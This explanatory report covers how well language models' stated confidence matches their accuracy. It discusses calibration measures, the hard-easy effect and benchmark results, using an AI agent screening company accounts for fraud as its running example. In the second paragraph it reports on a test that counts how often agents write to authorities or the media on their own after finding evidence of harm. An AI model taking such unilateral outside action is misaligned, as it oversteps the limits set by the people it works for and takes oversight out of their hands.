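# Calibration of language models' stated confidence on ambiguous real-world judgments

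## What it means for a stated confidence to be calibrated

When a user asks a language model how sure it is of an answer, it will reply with a number such as 90 percent. The model is calibrated if these numbers match how often it is right, so that 90 percent of the judgments it makes with 90 percent confidence turn out to be correct. The idea is much older than language models. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) counts meteorologists among the first to have thought about it, since forecasts of a 70 percent chance of rain can be checked against a long enough record of wet and dry days.

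Suppose a company has an AI agent, meaning a language model with access to tools such as email, review a firm's accounts and raise an alarm only if it is at least 95 percent sure that fraud is occurring. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, a test of similar situations that counts how often agents write to government authorities or the media after finding evidence of great harm. The 95 percent rule works as intended only if the agent is right about 95 times in 100 when it states 95 percent confidence. If it is right only 75 times in 100, one in four alarms accuses an innocent firm, rather than the one in twenty the company accepted.

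A threshold like this one has a rationale in costs, and the rationale depends on calibration too. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) models an agent that either acts on its own judgment or hands the case to a human. Handing over costs the human some labor, $c_\ell$; acting on a wrong judgment costs more, $c_w$. An agent whose judgment has probability $p$ of being right pays $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average for acting, so the two courses cost the same at

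$$p = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

and above that point it should act. A threshold of 95 percent therefore suits a case in which a false alarm costs twenty times as much as a human check. The paper derives its optimal threshold for an agent whose probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and then lets the agent's estimates run too high by a fixed amount. If that amount is 20 percentage points, the agent acts when its true chance of being right is 75 percent, and the expected cost of its errors there is five times the cost of asking someone.

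### Token probability and stated confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability, called a token probability, for every token it could write next. If the question is "Is fraud occurring, yes or no?", the model might give 0.72 to "yes", 0.18 to "no" and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens. Counting only the two permitted answers, the probability of "yes" is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. Token probabilities do not appear in the reply, and only someone with access to the model's internal output can read them.

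A model's stated confidence is the number it writes when someone asks how sure it is. Much of the literature calls this verbalized confidence, after the term "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022). Lin, Hilton and Evans wanted a written number because token probabilities measure the wrong thing when an answer is longer than a word. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that is quite certain a firm invented its sales may still give a low probability to any one sentence saying so, because it is uncertain which of many possible wordings to use.

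In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labelled the possible answers (A), (B), (C), so that each answer corresponded to a single token. For open questions, they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read off the probability of "True". Both methods need access to the model's internals. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that users, and programs that act on a model's output, see only the text it generates. It also stresses that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so a study of one is not automatically evidence about the other.

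Researchers also choose how to ask for the number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked for a number between 0 and 1. For multiple-choice questions, they asked for one number per option and rescaled the numbers if they didn't add up to 1. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had the model reason, then answer, then write its confidence, so the confidence can draw on everything before it. *CALIBER* (2026) studies where the confidence is placed, since a confidence written before the reasoning can be based only on the question.

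Training also affects the two numbers differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of text and becomes a base model, which only predicts how a text continues. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes further training on chosen examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or code. Pre-training acts directly on token probabilities, because a model that predicts text well must assign each continuation a probability close to how often it occurs. But pre-training does not tie a written "95 percent" to how often the model is right.

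### Confidence in the answer and probability of fraud

"I am 95 percent sure" can refer to the answer, whatever it is, or to the claim that fraud is occurring. Most research on language models measures confidence in the answer, but the alarm rule concerns the probability of fraud. In a yes/no question, one is easy to convert into the other. If $c$ is the confidence that the answer is right, the probability of fraud is $c$ when the answer is "fraud" and $1-c$ when it is "no fraud". An agent that reports "no fraud, 95 percent sure" therefore gives fraud a probability of 5 percent. With three or more possible answers, the conversion fails because $1-c$ is the combined probability of all the other answers, and $c$ doesn't determine how to divide it among them.

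An agent's confidence in its answers can be calibrated overall but not for each kind of answer, even when the question is yes/no. Suppose an agent gives 60 answers with 95 percent confidence and 57 are right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If 50 of those answers were "no fraud", all of them right, and 10 were "fraud", with 7 right, then its fraud alarms were right only 70 percent of the time. Kull and colleagues would say this agent has confidence calibration but lacks classwise calibration, which requires the stated probability of each class (here, fraud) to match how often that class occurs among cases given that probability. A published result on confidence in answers therefore does not show how often an alarm will be right, especially when fraud is rare and most answers are "no fraud".

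### Measuring it on 100 judgments

The formal definition of perfect calibration in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, is

$$P(\text{answer right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Researchers can only estimate calibration from samples, because the definition covers an unlimited run of cases and every possible value of $p$. Suppose the agent has judged 100 sets of accounts, answering "fraud" or "no fraud" and stating its confidence each time, and that it used only two confidence levels.

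| Stated confidence | Judgments | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| All | 100 | 71 | 29 | 71% |

The simplest measure is overconfidence, which Michael and colleagues take over from psychology:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{share right}$$

Mean confidence is 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 80 = 89 percent. The agent is right 71 percent of the time, so subtracting that from its mean confidence shows that it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. A negative difference would mean underconfidence. Language models are more often overconfident than underconfident, though not on every task.

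Because overconfidence is a difference of averages, errors in opposite directions can cancel. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time when it says 90, and 70 percent of the time when it says 60, has an overconfidence of zero if it uses each number equally often, although both numbers are off by ten points. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. It sorts the judgments into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin without its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of judgments in each bin:

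$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of judgments in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of judgments, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of judgments in the bin that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their mean confidence. For the 100 judgments, ECE is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.18. This equals the overconfidence only because confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence alongside it.

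ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins. For the agent whose errors cancelled, a single bin from 50 to 100 percent would contain both groups and lower the ECE from 0.10 to zero. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins plus an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1. For this reason alone, small differences in ECE between papers deserve little weight.

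Calibration at 95 percent is also hard to check with a small sample. Over 60 judgments at 95 percent, a calibrated agent should get 57 right on average, and 45 is far too few to be bad luck. Over 20 judgments it should average 19 right, but about one time in thirteen it would get 17 (85 percent) or fewer. An evaluator therefore needs many judgments at that level, with known answers, to tell whether the agent is right 95 or 85 percent of the time.

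The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the judgment was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right judgment at 95 percent adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so confident mistakes raise the score the most. The score for the 100 judgments is (45 × 0.0025 + 15 × 0.9025 + 26 × 0.04 + 14 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.2365. An agent that always said 50 percent would score 0.25, so this one gained very little by stating higher confidence. For a yes/no question, the score is the same whether the number is confidence in the answer or probability of fraud, because switching from one to the other flips both the probability and the outcome.

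Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If judgments of some kind are right with frequency $q$ and the agent states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and the agent controls only the first term, which vanishes at $p = q$. Averaged over all judgments, the first term is the calibration loss. The second, the refinement loss, is the uncertainty that remains within the groups the agent has formed. In the example the calibration loss is 0.033 and the refinement loss 0.2035, which add up to 0.2365.

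What the agent's numbers do to separate right judgments from wrong ones is called discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a right judgment, picked at random, carries a higher confidence than a wrong judgment picked at random, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

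The 71 right and 29 wrong judgments form 2,059 pairs of one right and one wrong judgment. The right judgment has the higher stated confidence in 630 pairs, the wrong judgment has it in 390, and 1,039 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (630 + 519.5) / 2,059, or about 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would be the same if the agent had said 60 and 45 percent instead of 95 and 80.

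Now replace every one of the agent's numbers with 71 percent. Seventy-one percent of the judgments are right, so the ECE falls to zero, and the Brier score improves to about 0.206. Yet the number has become useless for telling which judgments to trust, and under a 95 percent rule the agent would never raise an alarm. Compare a third version, which changes each 95 to 75 and each 80 to 65:

| Stated numbers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
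|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 80%, as given | 0.18 | 0.2365 | 0.56 |
| 71% throughout | 0 | 0.2059 | 0.50 |
| 75% and 65% | 0 | 0.2035 | 0.56 |

The corrected numbers are hardly better than the constant because the agent's two levels held little information. Subtracting 15 or 20 points repairs the calibration of an agent like this but barely improves its ability to pick out its own mistakes. Several papers warn that good calibration can hide this weakness, as it does in the middle row. *CALIBER* separates agreement with the average from what it calls failure prediction, and Wang and colleagues report AUROC next ​to ECE for the same reason. The weakness is easy to miss with fraud. If the prevalence of fraud (the share of firms in which it is present) is 3 percent, an agent can be perfectly calibrated by putting the probability at 3 percent for every firm, without reading anything about them.

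Calibration is a property of a collection of judgments. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models built to return decisions, quotes a vendor's caution that such rates "describe groups of predictions, not a guarantee about any single answer". It adds that good overall calibration can hide poor calibration in some groups of cases. An agent could be overconfident about small family firms and underconfident about listed companies, yet appear well calibrated across both. Someone who used it only on family firms could not tell from the overall figure that it was overconfident about them.

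### What "ambiguous" can mean

Computing any of these measures requires knowing which judgments were right. That is easy for trivia or arithmetic, but the judgments people most want help with are often ambiguous, and "ambiguous" covers several different situations.

Often a question has a definite answer, but the model sees too little evidence to determine it. For example, a company's accounts may show large payments to a consultancy with no invoices. The consultancy either did the work or did not, and a researcher measuring calibration must find out which from another source, such as a later investigation, which can itself miss a fraud. With so little evidence, a calibrated agent should usually state a middling confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty in the input, such as missing context, from uncertainty due to the model's own lack of knowledge, and note that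 the standard measures treat the two alike. The remedies differ, since an agent that does not know an accounting rule can look it up, while one whose file lacks the invoices should hold back until someone supplies them.

In other cases the outcome lies in the future, such as whether the firm will have to restate its accounts within a year. Calibration keeps its ordinary meaning, but the forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, and the question must define in advance what will count as a restatement. A single outcome shows little. If the model said 70 percent and the firm never had to restate its accounts, 70 percent may still have been a good estimate, and only a long series of resolved questions can show whether it was.

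The definition is hardest to apply when people disagree about whether a category fits, which can happen even when the facts are complete. Suppose a firm booked a sale in December that the customer could cancel until February. Everyone can see this, but of 100 accountants, 70 call it fraud and 30 call it aggressive but honest bookkeeping. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, observe that the usual definition of calibration assumes predictions are either right or wrong, and that it breaks down under the common practice of treating the majority's label as the right answer. If there are 100 such files, each with a 70–30 split, a model that answers "fraud, 70 percent" every time matches the accountants' opinion exactly. Scored against the majority label, however, it is right every time with only 70 percent confidence, so its expected calibration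 error (ECE) is 0.30. A model that says 100 percent every time gets a perfect ECE of zero, though 30 of the 100 accountants disagree with it on every file.

For such cases, Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities on each file with the spread of human opinion, instead of scoring against the majority label. A model is then calibrated on a file if the probability it gives each label equals the share of people who would choose that label. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but draw the label at random from the annotators' answers, as if asking one randomly chosen accountant, and average over many draws. Under that scoring, the model whose stated confidence is 70 percent has an ECE of about zero and the model whose stated confidence is 100 percent has one of about 0.30, the reverse of the result under majority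 labels. Tao and colleagues argue that their method matches practice, where a user usually gets one person's verdict rather than a poll.

A stated confidence of 70 percent that a case is fraud can mean that 70 in 100 competent people would call it fraud, or that there is a 70 percent chance the directors set out to deceive their investors. Real fraud cases tend to raise both questions, because the file is incomplete and accountants would disagree about it even if it were complete. An instruction to act when "95 percent sure of fraud" does not specify which meaning applies.

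## Tests on questions with known answers

Most of the evidence on stated confidence comes from tests that use questions with an answer key. Researchers ask a model to answer each question and state its confidence, mark the answers against the key, and compare the stated confidences with the share of answers that were right. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but free answers take more judgment because a model may write "Samuel Clemens" where the key has "Mark Twain". Some researchers use a second language model to decide whether such answers match, and others use a matching program.

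### Early results

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave five models questions from eight datasets, including arithmetic problems, professional law and business ethics. Their simplest prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence level. Most of the stated confidence levels were between 80 and 100 percent. Averaged over the eight datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.520 for GPT-3, 0.461 for Vicuna, 0.436 for LLaMA 2, 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. The models' confidence was also a weak guide to which answers were correct. GPT-4 had the highest average AUROC, at 0.627, and GPT-3 was at 0.513, where 0.5 is chance.

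In one of their results, ECE improved without any change in the stated confidence. On a set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.310 with the plain prompt and 0.064 when the researchers told it to reason step by step first. With the second prompt, it got 93.6 percent of the problems right and stated 100 percent confidence on every one. ECE fell because accuracy rose, and the stated confidence still couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong. Calibration can improve in the same way in a newer model.

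Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason through each arithmetic problem five times and used the agreement among its answers as the measure of confidence. This measure had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.548 for the model's stated confidence. The agreement among answers therefore contained a good deal of information about the model's mistakes that its stated confidence left out.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, reached a more favorable result in the same year. They tested five assistants trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite a common misconception (TruthfulQA). They wanted to compare stated confidence with the probability the model itself gave an answer, but several of the companies did not release token probabilities.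 So they asked each question ten times and took the share of the most common answer. A model that answered "Lisbon" in seven of ten attempts gave it a probability of 0.7. Their ECE figures for two of the models were:

| Model and source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, share of ten attempts | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, stated with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
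| ChatGPT, stated with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, share of ten attempts | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in every column. But on the science and misconception questions, writing a number helped only a little, and most of the gain came from asking for four different guesses with a probability for each. Tian and colleagues relate this to an old finding that people become less overconfident when they have to consider how the opposite might be true. The advantage was also less general than the paper's title suggests. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than the estimate from its ten attempts on two of the three question sets. Llama 2's stated confidence had a lower ECE but was worse at ranking the trivia and science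 answers by reliability.

Michael and colleagues later made a similar comparison, using token probabilities read directly from GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, and found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because their models reasoned before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" has a high probability even if the reasoning was doubtful.

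The 2023 figures also vary widely by subject. When asked for one guess, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.024 on trivia questions and 0.350 on questions about misconceptions, so a single figure for its calibration would mean very little.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a set of analyses in advance, and they list where they departed from the plan. They tested six ordinary chat models and five marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The questions came from BoolQ (true-or-false trivia), SciQ, the SAT reading section, the logic puzzles of the LSAT law-school admission test, HaluEval, and a new test named LifeEval. For HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false, told each model that the answer was its own, and asked only how likely that answer was to be correct.

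Across the question sets, mean confidence was 88 percent and the models were right 79 percent of the time, which makes them overconfident by 9 points. That average depends heavily on the mix of questions. The following table gives overconfidence in percentage points for four of the models, calculated from the published accuracy and confidence on each set:

| Model | LSAT logic | HaluEval | BoolQ | SciQ | SAT reading |
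|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat) | +50 | +24 | +8 | −5 | −14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | +26 | +44 | +8 | −5 | −16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | +1 | +8 | +14 | −2 | −6 |
| o3 (reasoning) | −15 | +2 | −3 | −15 | −22 |

SciQ and SAT reading were easy for nearly all the models, and every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident on both. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o solved 36 percent while stating 86 percent confidence, and o3 solved 97 percent while stating 82 percent confidence. Difficulty therefore has to be judged separately for each model. The models also didn't all err in the same direction. o3 was underconfident on four of these five sets. On HaluEval, it was nearly calibrated, while Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong about half the time and overconfident by 44 points.

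The logic results are based on 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only questions for which all eleven models returned a usable answer. A 50-point gap is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size, but the exact figures could differ on the full set.

### LifeEval

LifeEval keeps the task the same and changes only how hard it is. This can isolate the effect of difficulty, which comparing question sets cannot do, since logic puzzles differ from reading passages in many other ways. In a typical question, the model must estimate the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, then state how certain it is that the estimate is within 5 years of the truth. Other questions allow an error of 1, 10 or 20 years.

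The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For each sex and each age $i$, the tables give the probability $q_i$ that someone who reaches that age dies at it. If the person has already reached age $a$, the probability of living to age $i$ is

$$S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} (1-q_j)$$

and an estimate of $k$ years with a permitted error of $r$ is right with probability

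$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i .$$

Suppose the tables gave a woman a 30 percent chance of dying at 98, 33 percent at 99 and 36 percent at 100, in each case if she reaches that age. If a model knows that she has reached 98 and guesses that she will die at 99, with one year of error allowed, its probability of being right is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.33 + 0.70 × 0.67 × 0.36, or about 0.70. If it states 85 percent confidence, it is overconfident by 15 points on this one question. Other tests can show such a gap only as an average over many questions, because each of their answers is either right or wrong.

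The tables also determine the best possible guess and the maximum accuracy for each question. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as one minus this maximum. The maximum averages 56.8 percent over the whole test, so even a perfect forecaster would be wrong on more than two questions in five.

On the hardest questions, which allowed one year of error, the models stated 34.2 percent confidence on average, but their true probability of being right was 9.6 percent. On the easiest, which allowed 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent and their true probability was 92.0 percent. The reasoning models guessed ages hardly better than the chat models, with mean scores of 54.2 and 52.8 percent, but their confidence matched their true probability of being right much more closely. Their mean ECE was 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between confidence and true probability was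 0.94, against 0.48.

The researchers also measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as difficulty rises, while a slope of about 1 means the model states much the same confidence however hard the question is. The slope averaged 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and a mean confidence of 80 percent.

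Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public and probably in the training data. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the reasoning behind each answer for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of such recall in about 71 percent of the answers from both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. When the researchers removed every answer with any sign of recall, the reasoning models still had a lower ECE than the chat models, 0.044 against 0.133, but DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each had fewer than 50 answers left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because it had 692 answers left, with an ECE of 0.037. Claude Sonnet 4 had 483 answers left and an ECE of 0.071, not far below the 0.084 of GPT-4o, a chat model. Reasoning probably helps on this task, but the amount differs between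 models.

### Why difficulty produces overconfidence

Psychologists have known the pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect, meaning overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, which can produce the effect without vanity or wishful thinking.

Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on half the questions in a test and 50 percent of the time on the other half, but has no way to distinguish the two halves. Its best option is to state 70 percent confidence on every question. It is then perfectly calibrated over the whole test, since 70 percent of its answers are right. But sorting the questions by difficulty shows that it is overconfident by 20 points on the hard half and underconfident by 20 points on the easy half.

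A model that can partly tell them apart will show a weaker version of the same thing. Let $a$ be its true accuracy on a group of questions, $m$ the confidence it falls back on when it has no information about difficulty, and $b$, between 0 and 1, the degree to which its confidence follows its accuracy. Then

$$c = m + b(a-m), \qquad c - a = (1-b)(m-a).$$

Overconfidence, $c-a$, is positive when accuracy is below $m$ and negative when accuracy is above $m$. It is zero on both sides of $m$ only if $b = 1$.

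A straight line through the hardest and easiest LifeEval results gives $b = 0.56$, because confidence rises by 46 points while the true probability rises by 82. The same line gives an $m$ of about 66 percent. The models' average accuracy on the test was about 53 percent, so the level they fall back on is also too high. Noise can explain why the errors at the two ends have opposite signs, but not why the models are overconfident on average. Michael and colleagues also think noise is only part of the explanation, and suggest that a model may lack relevant knowledge and be unaware of the gap.

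Poor calibration is harder to excuse on LifeEval than in the example with two halves, because the LifeEval question states the permitted error. Guessing within one year is clearly harder than guessing within twenty, but the chat models mostly failed to use this information.

### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the ConfidenceBench test for 15 models, most of them more recent. One of the researchers wrote the test's 200 four-option questions by hand and kept them private, so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions concern physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer. A third quarter ask for an exact word from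 a famous book, and the rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each model answered every question three times. A random guesser who always states 25 percent confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer's 0.105.

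| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The lead over the human is too small to mean anything. The two models' scores varied by 0.006 and 0.012 between runs, and the comparison rests on one person who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The last column is more informative. It shows the score each would have had by stating the same confidence on every question, equal to their overall accuracy. The human's actual score was half that, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's was a little over a quarter lower. Gemini matched the human mostly by getting more answers right, which made up for being worse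 at telling which of its answers were right. The human also had a lower ECE than any of the 15 models.

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last by a wide margin, behind Google's previous generation, and its stated confidences were worse than useless by the measure in the last column. The best models were instead underconfident on the supposedly unknowable questions. They tended to state 25 percent, the chance of guessing correctly at random, but were right considerably more often, so those questions can't have been entirely unknowable.

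Choosing among four options is still a long way from reviewing a firm's accounts. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, came closer with a folder of invented financial documents, such as filings, credit memos and committee minutes. He gave models from six companies tools for searching it and asked 41 questions, each designed to need between two and five linked look-ups. In the "clean" condition the folder held only the documents that contained the answer. In the "buried" condition it held everything. Each model attempted each question three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. He reports two models in detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and their answers with a confidence of 90 or more came out as follows:

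| Model and condition | Answers at 90–100 | Mean confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5, clean | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5, buried | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence and was right about 82 percent of the time. A rule of acting on answers with at least 90 percent confidence would have accepted all its answers in the clean condition, including the 21 wrong ones. At 90 percent and above, Fable 5 was almost exactly calibrated on clean material and somewhat overconfident when it had to find the evidence first. It was less well calibrated between 80 and 89 percent, where only 13 of its 20 clean answers were right. Over all 123 clean answers, its mean confidence of about 92 percent was still close to its accuracy of 89 percent.

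Sánchez audited his matching program and found that it had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". A more lenient program changed 46 answers across the six models from wrong to right. He also checked the questions against their documents and found that two of the 41 were defective. The share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more was 72 percent under the original marking and about 50 percent under a provisional corrected marking. The 16-point gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore probably somewhat too large. The contrast between the two models is harder to attribute to marking, since one gave a range of confidences and the other put nearly all of them at the top of the scale.

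### Wrong and nearly certain

An agent that acts only when its confidence exceeds a high threshold is particularly exposed to wrong answers given with close to 100 percent confidence. ECE barely distinguishes these errors from milder ones. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) propose the Behavioral Alignment Score, which does distinguish them.

They imagine a user who accepts a model's answer only if its confidence is at least some threshold $t$. Accepting a right answer earns the user 1, declining to use an answer earns 0, and accepting a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, which is the cost that makes $t$ the sensible threshold. For a user with a threshold of 95 percent, a wrong answer costs 19 times what a right one earns. The score averages the user's gain over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For an answer with confidence $s$ this comes to

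$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The new measure scores a wrong answer at −0.81 when the stated confidence is 80 percent, −2.05 at 95 percent and −5.91 at 99.9 percent, with no lower limit. The Brier penalties for the same errors are only 0.64, 0.90 and just under 1. Both measures are proper scoring rules.

Two models can have the same ECE even if one is much more overconfident on some answers. Suppose both are right on 20 percent of their answers. The first always states 90 percent confidence. The second states 99.9 percent on half its answers and 80.1 percent on the other half, and is equally accurate on both. Both models have an ECE of 0.70, but the first scores −0.94 on the new measure and the second −2.51, because 40 percent of the second model's answers are wrong and given with 99.9 percent confidence.

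Wu and colleagues found a similar pair of real models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium were right on 19.4 and 20.2 percent of the questions, with ECEs of 0.681 and 0.688. Llama 3.3 scored lower, at −2.97 compared with −1.26, because it stated near-certainty on more of its wrong answers. All twelve models in the study had negative scores and ECEs of 0.49 or more on SimpleQA, but some of them had ECEs below 0.03 on multiple-choice medical questions. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) also reports large negative scores for agents, because their stated confidence was close to the maximum on attempts that had failed.

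The extreme numbers are fairly easy to remove. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for three guesses with a probability each, its score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. When they instead corrected its confidences with a curve fitted to other questions with known answers, ECE fell to 0.015 and the score rose to 0.024. But a model that stated 19.4 percent for every question would score about 0.020. The correction lowered Llama 3.3's confidence enough to bring its score above zero, but gave users hardly any help in picking out which answers to accept.

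### What an answer key leaves out

Every test in this section uses questions whose answers were settled beforehand. Xiong and colleagues used only questions with a unique true answer, and Tian and colleagues used only short questions, mostly of factual recall. Questions that divide experts usually have no answer key, or one that records the majority view. The tests therefore mostly measure calibration when the model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, and provide little information about calibration when the evidence itself is inconclusive.

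LifeEval is a partial exception. Nobody can know when a particular man will die, so a model should not state certainty, however much information it has. But the researchers could score its stated confidence only because the government has counted deaths by age and sex. An accountant who finds large payments to a consultancy and no invoices has no comparable count of how often such cases are fraud.

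Tests with answer keys are also poorly suited to scoring a refusal to judge. *ConfidenceBench* counts a refusal as a random guess with 25 percent confidence. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. Such a reply is unusable on a trivia question, but it could be correct when an agent's file lacks the invoices needed to make a judgment.

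## Why stated confidence falls on a few round numbers

A model asked for a confidence between 0 and 100 usually uses only a handful of the 101 possible whole numbers. The high confidence levels that Xiong and colleagues collected in 2023 were typically multiples of five, and newer models follow much the same pattern.

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) measured how concentrated models' stated confidence is on a few numbers. Six models answered 1,000 exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and the 817 questions about common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. After each answer, the model had to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

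| Model | Most common number | Share of answers given it | Share of those that were right | Three most common numbers together | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
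| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

Each model's three most common confidence values account for more than 78 percent of its answers. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. GPT-5.2's top three values cover 83.2, 85.8 and 81.5 percent of its answers on the separate datasets, which cannot average to the published 85.3 percent.

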